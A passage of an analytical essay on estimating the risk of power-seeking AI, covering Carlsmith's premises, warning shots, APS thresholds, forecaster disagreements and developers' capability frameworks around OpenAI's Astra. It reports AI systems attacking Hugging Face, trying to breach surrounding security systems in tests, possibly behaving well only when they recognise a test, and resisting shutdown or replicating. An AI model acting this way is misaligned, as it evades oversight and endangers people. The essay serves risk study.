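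The calculation also assumes that the years are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that our defences have a serious flaw, and that the annual risk is 10% if they do and zero if they don't. The risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the risk over 20 years is only about 0.9%. Each year without a disaster would be evidence that the flaw doesn't exist.

The total risk also depends on the number of developers. Carlsmith warns that small risks can accumulate across many actors, each of whom may reasonably think its own system adds little danger. If ten developers each created an independent annual risk of 0.1%, the total over 20 years would be about 18%. In practice the total would be lower, because developers use similar methods and rely on some of the same defences, so their risks would overlap. But no developer could estimate the total by looking only at its own system.

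### Warning shots

Time spent below the threshold can also make people safer. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for early power-seeking by systems weak enough to correct. He expects weaker systems to seek power when people will catch them, because they are worse at predicting when they will get caught. He cites Ben Garfinkel's 2020 argument that if progress is gradual, people should notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic and will probably not keep building systems that fail in the same way.

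Carlsmith thinks relying on this would be too optimistic. People may notice a problem without being able to solve it. If developers punish a system for lying, for example, they may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect. Warning shots may also become rarer as systems get better at predicting which attempts will fail, and developers might mistake the decline for progress. Finally, some developers may carry on regardless, for profit or because they fear falling behind.

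Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the highest levels of government began paying attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began forming in the 1980s. Emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote in 2021. Harm from AI may be quicker and easier to trace to its source, which would make a response more likely.

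The attack on Hugging Face fits Carlsmith's description of a warning shot. OpenAI paused some of its training in response, much faster than the comparison with climate change would suggest. But OpenAI also said the behaviour had begun well before the attack, so the earliest signs hadn't been enough to prevent it.

The pause didn't stop progress for long either. In September, two months after the attack, OpenAI released Astra, which is much better at hacking than its predecessor. A pause reduces later risk only if developers use the time to fix the cause of the problem or strengthen their defences. Astra's release doesn't show that OpenAI failed to do this, but any new safeguards have to work against a stronger system.

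Astra is still much worse at avoiding detection than at breaking in, which is some reason to expect more warnings. If that gap lasts, AI systems may keep getting caught for a while. But hiding from a network's defenders is a different skill from hiding bad intentions from a developer, and AI systems may not improve at both at the same rate.

In the risk function, an incident at one level can raise d at the next. It is also evidence that AI systems are hard to make safe, so an estimate of the risk can stay high even when people respond well. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to make safe. If they are hard to make safe, there is a 90% chance of an early incident and, without any response, a 20% chance of a later catastrophe. If they are easy to make safe, those chances are 10% and zero.

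Before any incident, and assuming no response, the forecaster puts the risk at 10%. An incident raises the probability that safety is hard to 90%, which raises the risk to 18%. If people respond well enough to halve the danger, the forecaster's estimate falls to 9%, close to the original 10%.

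## What happens to the probability estimates

A forecaster can revise an estimate because of an incident, or without learning anything new, by deciding that more systems count as APS systems. An invented forecast shows how much difference such a decision should make. It sorts possible futures by the highest level of capability and agency that AI systems reach by 2070.

| Highest level reached | What the systems are like | Chance of this level | Chance of catastrophe at this level | Contribution to the total |
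|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Useful tools that rarely plan | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Partial | Outstanding at a few power-conferring skills, with plans that last for hours or days | 35% | 1% | 0.35 points |
| Strong | Outstanding at several such skills, with plans that last for weeks | 30% | 8% | 2.4 points |
| Broad and sustained | Few important weaknesses, with goals that last for years | 15% | 25% | 3.75 points |
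| Total | | 100% | | 6.5% |

### Moving the threshold

To restate this forecast in Carlsmith's form, someone has to choose the level at which systems start to count as APS.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 equally likely futures, AI systems reach the strong level or higher in 900, and 123 of those 900 (13.7%) end in catastrophe. Another 7 catastrophes happen in the 700 futures where systems reach partial but not strong. Setting the threshold at strong excludes those 7 from the calculation. If the threshold is at partial, 1,600 futures meet it and they include all 130 catastrophes, but the risk given APS systems falls to 8.1%.

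| Threshold | Chance that systems reach it | Risk if they do | Product | Risk left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 80% | 8.1% | 6.5% | None |
| Strong | 45% | 13.7% | 6.15% | 0.35 points |
| Broad and sustained | 15% | 25% | 3.75% | 2.75 points |

Moving the threshold but keeping the old conditional probability is the serious mistake, because it mixes two readings of "APS system". A forecaster who lowers the threshold from strong to partial but still uses 13.7% raises the estimate to 80% × 13.7%, or 10.9%. Raising the threshold from partial to strong but keeping 8.1% lowers the estimate to 3.7%. A forecaster can safely move the threshold only by recalculating the conditional probability and adding the risk that remains below the threshold.

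That remaining risk may be hard to estimate. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) consider a similar problem, in which a decision-maker can't list everything that might happen. They suggest bounding how good or bad the unlisted outcomes could be, without giving them exact probabilities. A forecaster could likewise bound the risk below the threshold. If the risk in the 55% of futures below strong is between zero and 2%, the total is between 6.15% and 7.25%.

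The invented forecast also helps explain why merely calling Astra an APS system seemed to raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. If Astra belongs at the partial level, its existence rules out the futures in which AI stays weak, and the invented total rises from 6.5% to 8.1%. This rise comes from the news that someone has built Astra, not from the decision about what to call it. A forecaster who sets the APS threshold at strong also gets 8.1%, because the chance of reaching strong rises to 56%, which contributes 7.7 points, and the partial futures contribute the other 0.4.

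### Counting partial systems in part

A threshold treats partial systems as either fully APS or not APS at all. Fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, lets something belong to a category to any degree from 0 to 1. Zadeh (1968), in *Probability measures of Fuzzy events*, then extended probability to such categories. As *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) explains, the probability of a fuzzy event is the expected degree of membership:

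P(A) = Σ μ(x) × p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of level x, and μ(x) is the degree to which systems at that level count as APS. If μ is 0 for weak, 0.4 for partial and 1 for the two higher levels, the probability of APS systems is 0.4 × 35% + 30% + 15%, or 59%.

The forecaster also needs the risk given APS systems. *A Fundamental Probabilistic Fuzzy Logic Framework Suitable for Causal Reasoning* (2022) gives Zadeh's formula for the mean of a fuzzy event, which averages a quantity over all cases and gives each case a weight of μ(x) × p(x). With the chance of catastrophe as the quantity, the average is

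(0.4 × 0.35 + 2.4 + 3.75) / 0.59 ≈ 10.7%

Multiplying 59% by 10.7% gives 6.3%. This leaves out about 0.2 points, because the partial futures count for only 40% of their weight.

A group in which 40% of people put the threshold at partial and 60% at strong would produce the same figures. Their average probability of APS systems would be 59%, and the average of their products would be 6.3%. More generally, *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* treats a fuzzy category as equivalent to a set of nested exact categories, each with its own probability.

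However, a degree of membership is different from a degree of belief, so doubt about whether a system plans does not make it a partial agent. If each apparently partial system had a 40% chance of really being strong and a 60% chance of being weak, the risk in those futures would be 0.4 × 8%, or 3.2%, and the invented total would rise to 7.3%.

Dominitz and Manski point out that probabilities must add up to one, but degrees of membership need not. In this example, the degrees of membership add up to 2.4. The forecaster can therefore raise the membership of partial systems without changing anything else, but can raise the probability of the partial level only by lowering the probability of another level.

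Cheeseman rejected the distinction, arguing that the degree to which a person of a certain age counts as young is just the probability of "young" given that age. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* objects that this assumes "young" is an ordinary event, which either happens or doesn't.

The fuzzy calculation avoids an all-or-nothing decision, but someone has to choose a degree of membership (0.4 here). The choice hardly affects the risk estimate. Raising it to 0.7 increases the probability of APS systems from 59% to 69.5%, but the product only from 6.3% to 6.4%. Adding up the levels directly is a simpler way to estimate risk, since it gives the full 6.5% without a degree of membership.

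### How firm Carlsmith's estimate is

Carlsmith gives one credence for each premise and doesn't say how the risk varies among APS systems, so readers can't check his estimate level by level. He does describe how uncertain the result is.

Carlsmith calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. Developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident even if it didn't look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives. A system below the APS threshold might also seek power. But 5% is a lower bound only if his credences are right. If the credence for premise 3 should be 10% instead of 40%, the product falls to 1.3%.

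He doesn't think most of the danger comes from these other routes. The percentage point or two he would add for them is roughly 15% to 30% of the resulting total. If he learned that one or more of his premises were false, he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century.

Carlsmith's result ranges from about 0.1%, with low estimates for every premise, to about 40%, with high ones. A wide spread is hard to avoid when six credences are multiplied together. Halving all of them, for example, would reduce 5.1% to 0.08%. Carlsmith also tried drawing values at random from a range for each premise, which gave a narrower spread because six independent draws are rarely all low or all high. He notes that this method misses some correlations. If civilisation is bad at handling new technology, for instance, several premises could be more likely at once. Even his central estimate varies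 between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations come to mind.

He also suspects that his social circle affects his judgement, because he discusses AI risk mostly with people who worry about it.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, asked a range of people to review a draft and estimate the probability of each premise. Its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities of "imprecisely operationalized claims". Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put similar questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The table compares some of the answers, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster.

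| | Carlsmith (2021) | Tarsney | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible to build | 65% | 55% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 50% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 40% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
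| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, preferred the three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix and put the risk at more than 77%, almost four million times Thorstad's estimate.

In the invented forecast, lowering the threshold from strong to partial makes premise 1 much more likely and the other premises less likely, but hardly changes the total. Two people who disagree only about what counts as an APS system should therefore have similar totals, once they include the risk from systems below their thresholds. Even if they leave that risk out, moving the threshold in the invented forecast changes the total by less than a factor of two, so definitions can't explain a gap as large as the one between Thorstad and Soares.

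In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023), one superforecaster gave separate sets of forecasts for two definitions of "strategic awareness". Since the same person made both sets, the difference between them came from the definition. Carlsmith averaged the two because including both had distorted the median.

As a group, the superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith mainly about what power-seeking systems could achieve. Multiplying their probabilities for the first four premises gives a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. Including premise 5 lowers their figure to 0.5% and his to 5.4%. The eightfold difference on premise 5 itself looks more like a disagreement about how well people could fight back than a sign that the superforecasters had weaker systems in mind. They may have done, since they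 thought APS systems more likely to become feasible than he did, but premise 5 already assumes that misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, which should rule out many of the weakest systems.

The superforecasters gave Premise 6 a probability of only 40%, and Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of philosophy or ethics. Two people could agree about everything that would happen after an AI takeover and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

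The superforecasters' own overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their answers. Part of the gap may come from the way medians work. Imagine that three people estimate the probability of one premise, and of another given the first, as follows:

| | First premise | Other premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
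| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 4%, but the median forecaster puts the chance that both are true at 18%. The superforecasters' 1% is therefore a better summary of their overall view than 0.2%, though its accuracy still depends on how well they can judge such an unusual event.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, says he is not using Carlsmith's definition. He has in mind systems that can sustain chains of thought long and deep enough to, say, design nanomachines that could kill everyone. He also has a looser idea of planning, under which any system that could design a machine to do a particular job in the real world must be planning in some sense. He accepts that these differences might explain some of the apparent disagreement. If he imagines more dangerous systems than Carlsmith does, he should assign a higher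 probability to catastrophe once they exist, and perhaps a lower one to their arrival. But he gave 85% for feasibility by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 65%.

Much of the remaining disagreement is empirical. Soares doubts that many systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He called the coronavirus pandemic a "10 trillion dollar warning shot" and predicted that the world wouldn't even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he thought that an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people would provoke an extreme international response. He pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after much smaller accidents.

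### Whether Carlsmith has changed his estimate

Carlsmith didn't give new credences for the premises when he raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022, but his replies to Soares suggest a possible reason. He was considering a change to premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with complete disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed. Raising his credence in that premise from 40% to 80% would by itself have brought the product to 10.3%. He doesn't say that this is why he raised his estimate.

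The superforecasts moved Carlsmith slightly in the other direction, making him somewhat more sceptical of his own view in 2023, though he didn't give a new probability. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how much to defer to superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less established. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does.

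### The complaint about multiplying premises

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method pushes the estimate down. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain may give each premise a probability of around 50%. Multiplying the probabilities of n premises then gives about 1 in 2^n, which is 12.5% for three premises and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of premises.

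This mistake, often called the multiple-stage fallacy, is a failure to update on the earlier premises. Suppose half of all possible worlds are fragile and half are robust. Three things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and each has an independent 90% chance in a fragile world and a 10% chance in a robust one. Before we know which kind of world we live in, each has a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives 12.5%, but the correct calculation is

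0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

The chain rule gives the same answer if we use the right conditional probabilities, but people tend to put in the wrong numbers. Once one thing has gone wrong, we are probably in a fragile world, so the chance that the next also goes wrong rises to 82%. After two failures, the chance of a third is 89%.

Soares's three-premise estimate was 77%, but when he tested himself by quickly choosing numbers for all six premises, they multiplied to 69%. The gap is larger for Kokotajlo, whose overall estimate was 65% while his estimates for the six premises multiply to 44%. Some of that gap could come from catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

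Carlsmith's own estimates don't show this pattern. If the extra premises had lowered his estimate, his three-premise version should have given a higher result than his six-premise version, but it gives 4.6% and the six-premise version gives 5.1%. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he was already used to the six premises and tried to make the versions agree.

He also restated the argument as a list of ways for humanity to avoid disaster. Soares objects that this doesn't help, because any one of them is enough for survival. If each has a 50% chance of working given that the earlier ones have failed, six of them give humanity a 98% chance of survival. Soares would prefer a list of things that *all* have to go right. For example, he supposes humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If their probabilities are 50%,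 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without all three. If it always survives when it has them and has a 30% chance otherwise, its overall chance is about 46%, twice the product. Multiplying can therefore exaggerate danger as easily as hide it. The right number of steps depends on the argument. Carlsmith's example of one that needs several is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them.

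Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the draft, has a related complaint. He thinks Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. Readers may then overlook how small risks add up across many developers. Multiplying Lifland's credences gives 30%, and he puts the risk from any AI-related catastrophe at about 35% to 40%.

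Carlsmith answers that aiming for a good final state would raise too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse safe AI systems. That is a fair reason to limit the scope of the estimate, but it doesn't remove the problem of many developers, which arises within his own premises.

Adding up levels avoids part of the difficulty. An extra premise multiplies the result by another fraction, while an extra level only divides an existing group of futures. If the forecaster splits the strong level into two halves with risks of 6% and 10%, the halves together still contribute 2.4 points. The forecaster could still underestimate the risk *within* a level by breaking it into steps and treating them as independent.

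### Definitions and dates

Definitions have a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. The superforecasters in Carlsmith's project gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by then. Carlsmith notes that these answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but he leaves open whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap.

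The same group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070. Dividing their 1% overall estimate by their 80% for APS systems gives a risk of about 1.3% by 2070 if those systems become feasible. If AGI is defined more demandingly than APS systems, that would partly explain why the risk given AGI is higher, as in the invented forecast, but the 6% also covers another 130 years. Multiplying the 6% by the 80% for APS systems would repeat the mistake of changing the threshold without changing the conditional probability.

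Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has separate questions on "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI system. In July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker kind and October 2032 for the stronger, which must also physically assemble a model car. About 1,800 people had answered one question and about 1,900 the other. The two groups may differ, but both use the same site, so much of the four-year gap probably comes from the definitions.

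The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, to which the experts gave an 80% chance, so their chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%.

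The stricter definition can't be assumed to explain the whole difference between 2032 and 2050, because the institute chose its own panel and people who join Metaculus may expect faster progress. None of these definitions matches Carlsmith's. The institute's definition requires much greater breadth than an APS system needs but less skill than the best humans have, and it does not require the system to plan or understand power.

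The choice of definition matters most when the deadline is close to the expected arrival dates. According to Metaculus's forecasts, weakly general AI has a more than 50% chance of existing by the end of 2030, while general AI has a less than 50% chance. With a 2070 deadline, the choice between those two definitions should matter much less.

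## The case for keeping a sharp line

Moving the threshold in the invented forecast changed the total by less than a factor of two. A defender of Carlsmith's definition could conclude that agreeing on a line matters more than putting it in exactly the right place.

A fixed line also makes forecasts checkable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, notes that forecasting platforms have to define AGI by concrete criteria. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a forecast had come true. But these criteria also narrow the target, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

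### Ranking things that differ in many ways

Jaggedness may not rule out a single line, even though one system can be ahead of another on some skills and behind on others. Carlsmith answers a similar worry about intelligence in a footnote by pointing out that a mansion can be preferable to a shack, although houses also differ in many ways.

Suppose the mansion scores 9 out of 10 for comfort and 3 for running costs, and the shack scores 2 and 5. If a buyer gives running costs a weight of w, the mansion's total is 9(1 − w) + 3w and the shack's is 2(1 − w) + 5w. The mansion wins unless w is more than about 78%, so most buyers can agree on the ranking without agreeing on the weights. They would need to settle the weights to rank two similar flats, and deciding which side of the APS line Astra falls on is more like choosing between the flats.

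*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, to defend a blurry line. The parody argues that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because people vary in height, weight and volume and largeness has no standard measure. The same reasoning would rule out calling a container ship larger than a person.

The essay compares the arrival of AGI to the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee. That day comes even though nobody can say which day it is. Chimpanzees may still beat adult humans at a few things, but this hardly matters when humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and when chimpanzees survive because humans let them.

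The comparison is less helpful while the most capable systems are near the line. A reader commenting on the essay also predicts that AI systems will always do some things that look incredibly dumb, and that this will hamper a system attempting something very big. The commenter thinks an AI catastrophe would still be possible, but stranger than people imagine. If so, a line drawn where the last obvious weakness disappears could come too late.

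### A line that covers every task

Sarma and colleagues argue that AGI is a coherent threshold, however jagged systems are, if it is defined as performing *all* tasks at the level of a human expert. They are answering the objection that it isn't coherent, since uneven systems leave forecasters with no single dimension to track. Their definition doesn't require weighting tasks against each other, because failing one task is enough to keep a system below the threshold.

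The review acknowledges that this reply has limits. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. The review also says that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined.

An all-tasks line suits one part of the case for concern. The broad picture behind Carlsmith's argument is that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire, and he suggests that this picture may need fuller automation of human abilities than his capability condition implies. But an all-tasks line would leave out the less capable systems that his six premises also cover.

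A definition that refers to "all tasks" also has to say which tasks it covers. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that claims of general intelligence are undefined until someone states the family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. The paper also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make such a claim false.

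For example, suppose a system must succeed on at least 95% of tasks to qualify, and it succeeds on 95.5%. If one task in a hundred changes from a kind it can do to a kind it can't, its score falls to 94.5% and it no longer qualifies. Its abilities haven't changed, and a graded score would have changed only slightly.

A defender can meet most of this objection by publishing the tasks, the pass mark and the computing budget in advance. That would make the line exact, but someone would still have to show that those tasks are the ones that matter for danger.

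### Yes-or-no decisions

The best reason to keep a sharp line is that people have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start a training run, and a graded estimate of risk is not enough to settle them.

Suppose releasing a system would bring 2 units of benefit and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. The release is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 2%. On the S-curve used earlier, which rises to a maximum risk of 20%, the risk reaches 2% at about level 3.9. The risk increases gradually around that level, just as driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at one mile per hour over the speed limit. The graded account of risk therefore leads to a sharp line once someone uses it to make a decision.

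However, this line is a limit on risk, which depends on defences as well as capability. Stronger defences could make it reasonable to release a system that would have been too dangerous a year earlier. A fixed limit on capability doesn't allow for this.

Developers also have more than two options, because they can limit a release to different degrees by making a separate yes-or-no decision about each permission. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company would release the model but at first give only a group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities, then widen access for defenders. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around this training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

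A line fixed in advance is also harder to adjust once the results are in. Suppose a company scores a model 0.9 for hacking, 0.3 for biology and 0.5 for AI research, and promises not to release any model with a combined score above 0.6. Equal weights give 0.57, which allows release, but giving hacking half the weight and the others a quarter each gives 0.65, which doesn't. If the company chose the weights afterwards, it could justify any combined score from 0.3 to 0.9. A limit of 0.8 on hacking alone leaves much less room for argument. The risk function could also be adjusted afterwards, because nobody has measured the curves it needs.

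Developers can also move a sharp line, but outsiders can see the change and object to it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, announced that the company would handle the risks of persuasion outside its framework for dangerous capabilities and reduce the framework's levels to two. A small change to one of a dozen weights in a weighted score would be harder for outsiders to notice.

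### A lenient line as a screen

A lenient line makes sense when missing a dangerous model would be much worse than examining a harmless one. If five of 100 models are dangerous, a strict line might flag three of them and two harmless models, while a lenient line might flag all five and 20 harmless models. The lenient line requires 20 more reviews and catches two more dangerous models, so it is the better choice if missing one dangerous model is worse than doing ten extra reviews.

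OpenAI used its line in roughly this way in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had not yet classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity but could not rule that out. It paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. About three weeks later, it decided that Astra met the threshold. If it had waited for certainty, it would have done some of the riskiest work under weaker controls.

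Carlsmith's threshold can also work as a screen, as his "necessary, not sufficient" remark suggests. But the chance that a flagged model is dangerous depends heavily on where the line is drawn. In the example, it is 60% for the strict line and 20% for the lenient one.

### Separate lines for separate dangers

Developers can draw a separate line for each danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

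| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from only a broad goal |
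| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For a Critical model, the 2025 text also requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

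Separate lines for each capability suit jagged systems because a model's weaknesses in one area don't hide its strengths in another. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity while scoring below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in self-improvement. Separate lines also allow different responses. OpenAI requires protection against a model's own misaligned actions when it widely uses a model with High cybersecurity capability internally, but has no such requirement for High capability in biology, where the main concern is misuse.

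Anthropic reached a similarly mixed verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It treated the model as reaching its first chemical and biological threshold but not the second, which concerns novel weapons. It also found no sustained doubling of its research speed. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is a fivefold increase, so a lasting threefold increase would exceed the doubling Anthropic looked for but fall short of OpenAI's threshold. The companies may measure speed differently, but both must choose a point on a continuous scale.

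### How sharp the lines are

OpenAI combined automated tests with experts' assessments to decide whether Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

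In the experts' assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of skill, but the threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two. Irregular found that Astra solved none of the challenges it had predicted would be hardest. OpenAI's decision may well be right, especially as a precaution, but it required judgement about what counts as "many" and "well-protected". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of its capability tests.

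Danger thresholds therefore draw a sharp line between models that need certain safeguards and models that don't, but the words that define them are about as vague as "significant power". Who interprets those words also matters. Under OpenAI's rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about safeguards. The company's leaders can reject those recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

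### What separate lines miss

Some skills are dangerous only in combination. Suppose that to complete an attack, a system has to trick an employee, break into a network and stay hidden. One system has an 80% chance of succeeding at each stage, so it completes the attack 51% of the time. Another has a 95% chance at one stage and 20% at each of the others, so it succeeds only about 4% of the time. A line set at 90% for every skill would flag the second system and miss the first, which is far more dangerous.

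OpenAI's framework has a gap of this kind. It lists autonomous replication, the ability to survive, make copies of itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, as a topic for further research rather than one of its three main areas. Yet this ability is closer to the power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument than anything in the table. The definition also covers only systems that can do all this and cause severe harm *without* using skills from the three main areas. A system that paid for its computers by hacking would fall outside the definition, and it would not reach the cybersecurity threshold either if its hacking fell short of High.

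OpenAI's criteria for choosing the main areas also exclude some dangers. A danger must be measurable, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual disempowerment would be hard to measure and slow to do visible harm, and once it was impossible to remedy, a line would be useless.

The thresholds cover agency only in part. The Critical level for cybersecurity requires a model to work without human help or from only a broad goal. This tests whether the model can plan an attack, but not how often planning drives its behaviour, how long its goals last or whether it would seek power without being asked.

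In a separate experiment, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Astra is the more dangerous model by the capability threshold, but it behaved far better in this experiment. The result comes from a simulation run by the models' own developer, and a model might behave well because it recognises a test. Even so, it shows why a capability threshold can't replace a measure of what a model will do.

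A line for agency would need tests that different researchers could repeat. Lassiter and Bent say nobody had assembled a standard set of ways to measure the characteristics of agents, and their survey is an attempt to create one. The lack of good tests is also an obstacle for a graded account of agency.

Developers can cover some combinations by adding rules that join two conditions. Under a rule OpenAI already has, the company may have to report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model can carry out a long series of actions without human direction and has reached High or Critical in any main area. A similar rule could lower the hacking threshold for models that are also persuasive. Each new rule would make the framework fit the dangers better, but enough of them would make it almost as complicated as the risk function.

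### Grids of levels

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, divides progress into levels instead of drawing one line. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version, for a particular task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of tasks.

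The grid can show that a system is superhuman at hacking but only competent in general, which a single AGI threshold can't. Carlsmith's capability condition roughly corresponds to the grid's top narrow level, provided the skill confers power, which chess doesn't. The grid measures how good a system is, while the developers' thresholds are meant to measure what harm it could do.

The general levels also bring back the problem of combining scores. Suppose a system is above the 50th percentile on seven of ten skills and below it on three. If a competent system has to reach that percentile on most skills, this one qualifies when "most" means more than half but not when it means at least 80%. Five levels also create several boundaries to argue about instead of one, though a mistake at any of them usually matters less.

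Sarma and colleagues note that the framework also has an axis for autonomy. It runs from tools that people use to agents that act independently. Autonomy in this sense partly reflects how much freedom people choose to give a system, so it doesn't measure how persistently the system plans.

More levels can give earlier warning. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes the loss of an older chart that included a Medium level as a drawback, and raises the question of how quickly a model might go from High to Critical. In cybersecurity, that took about seven months, from February 2026, when OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, to September, when it announced that Astra was Critical. A level halfway between the two might have given the company a few more months to prepare its safeguards, if tests could show when a model had reached it.
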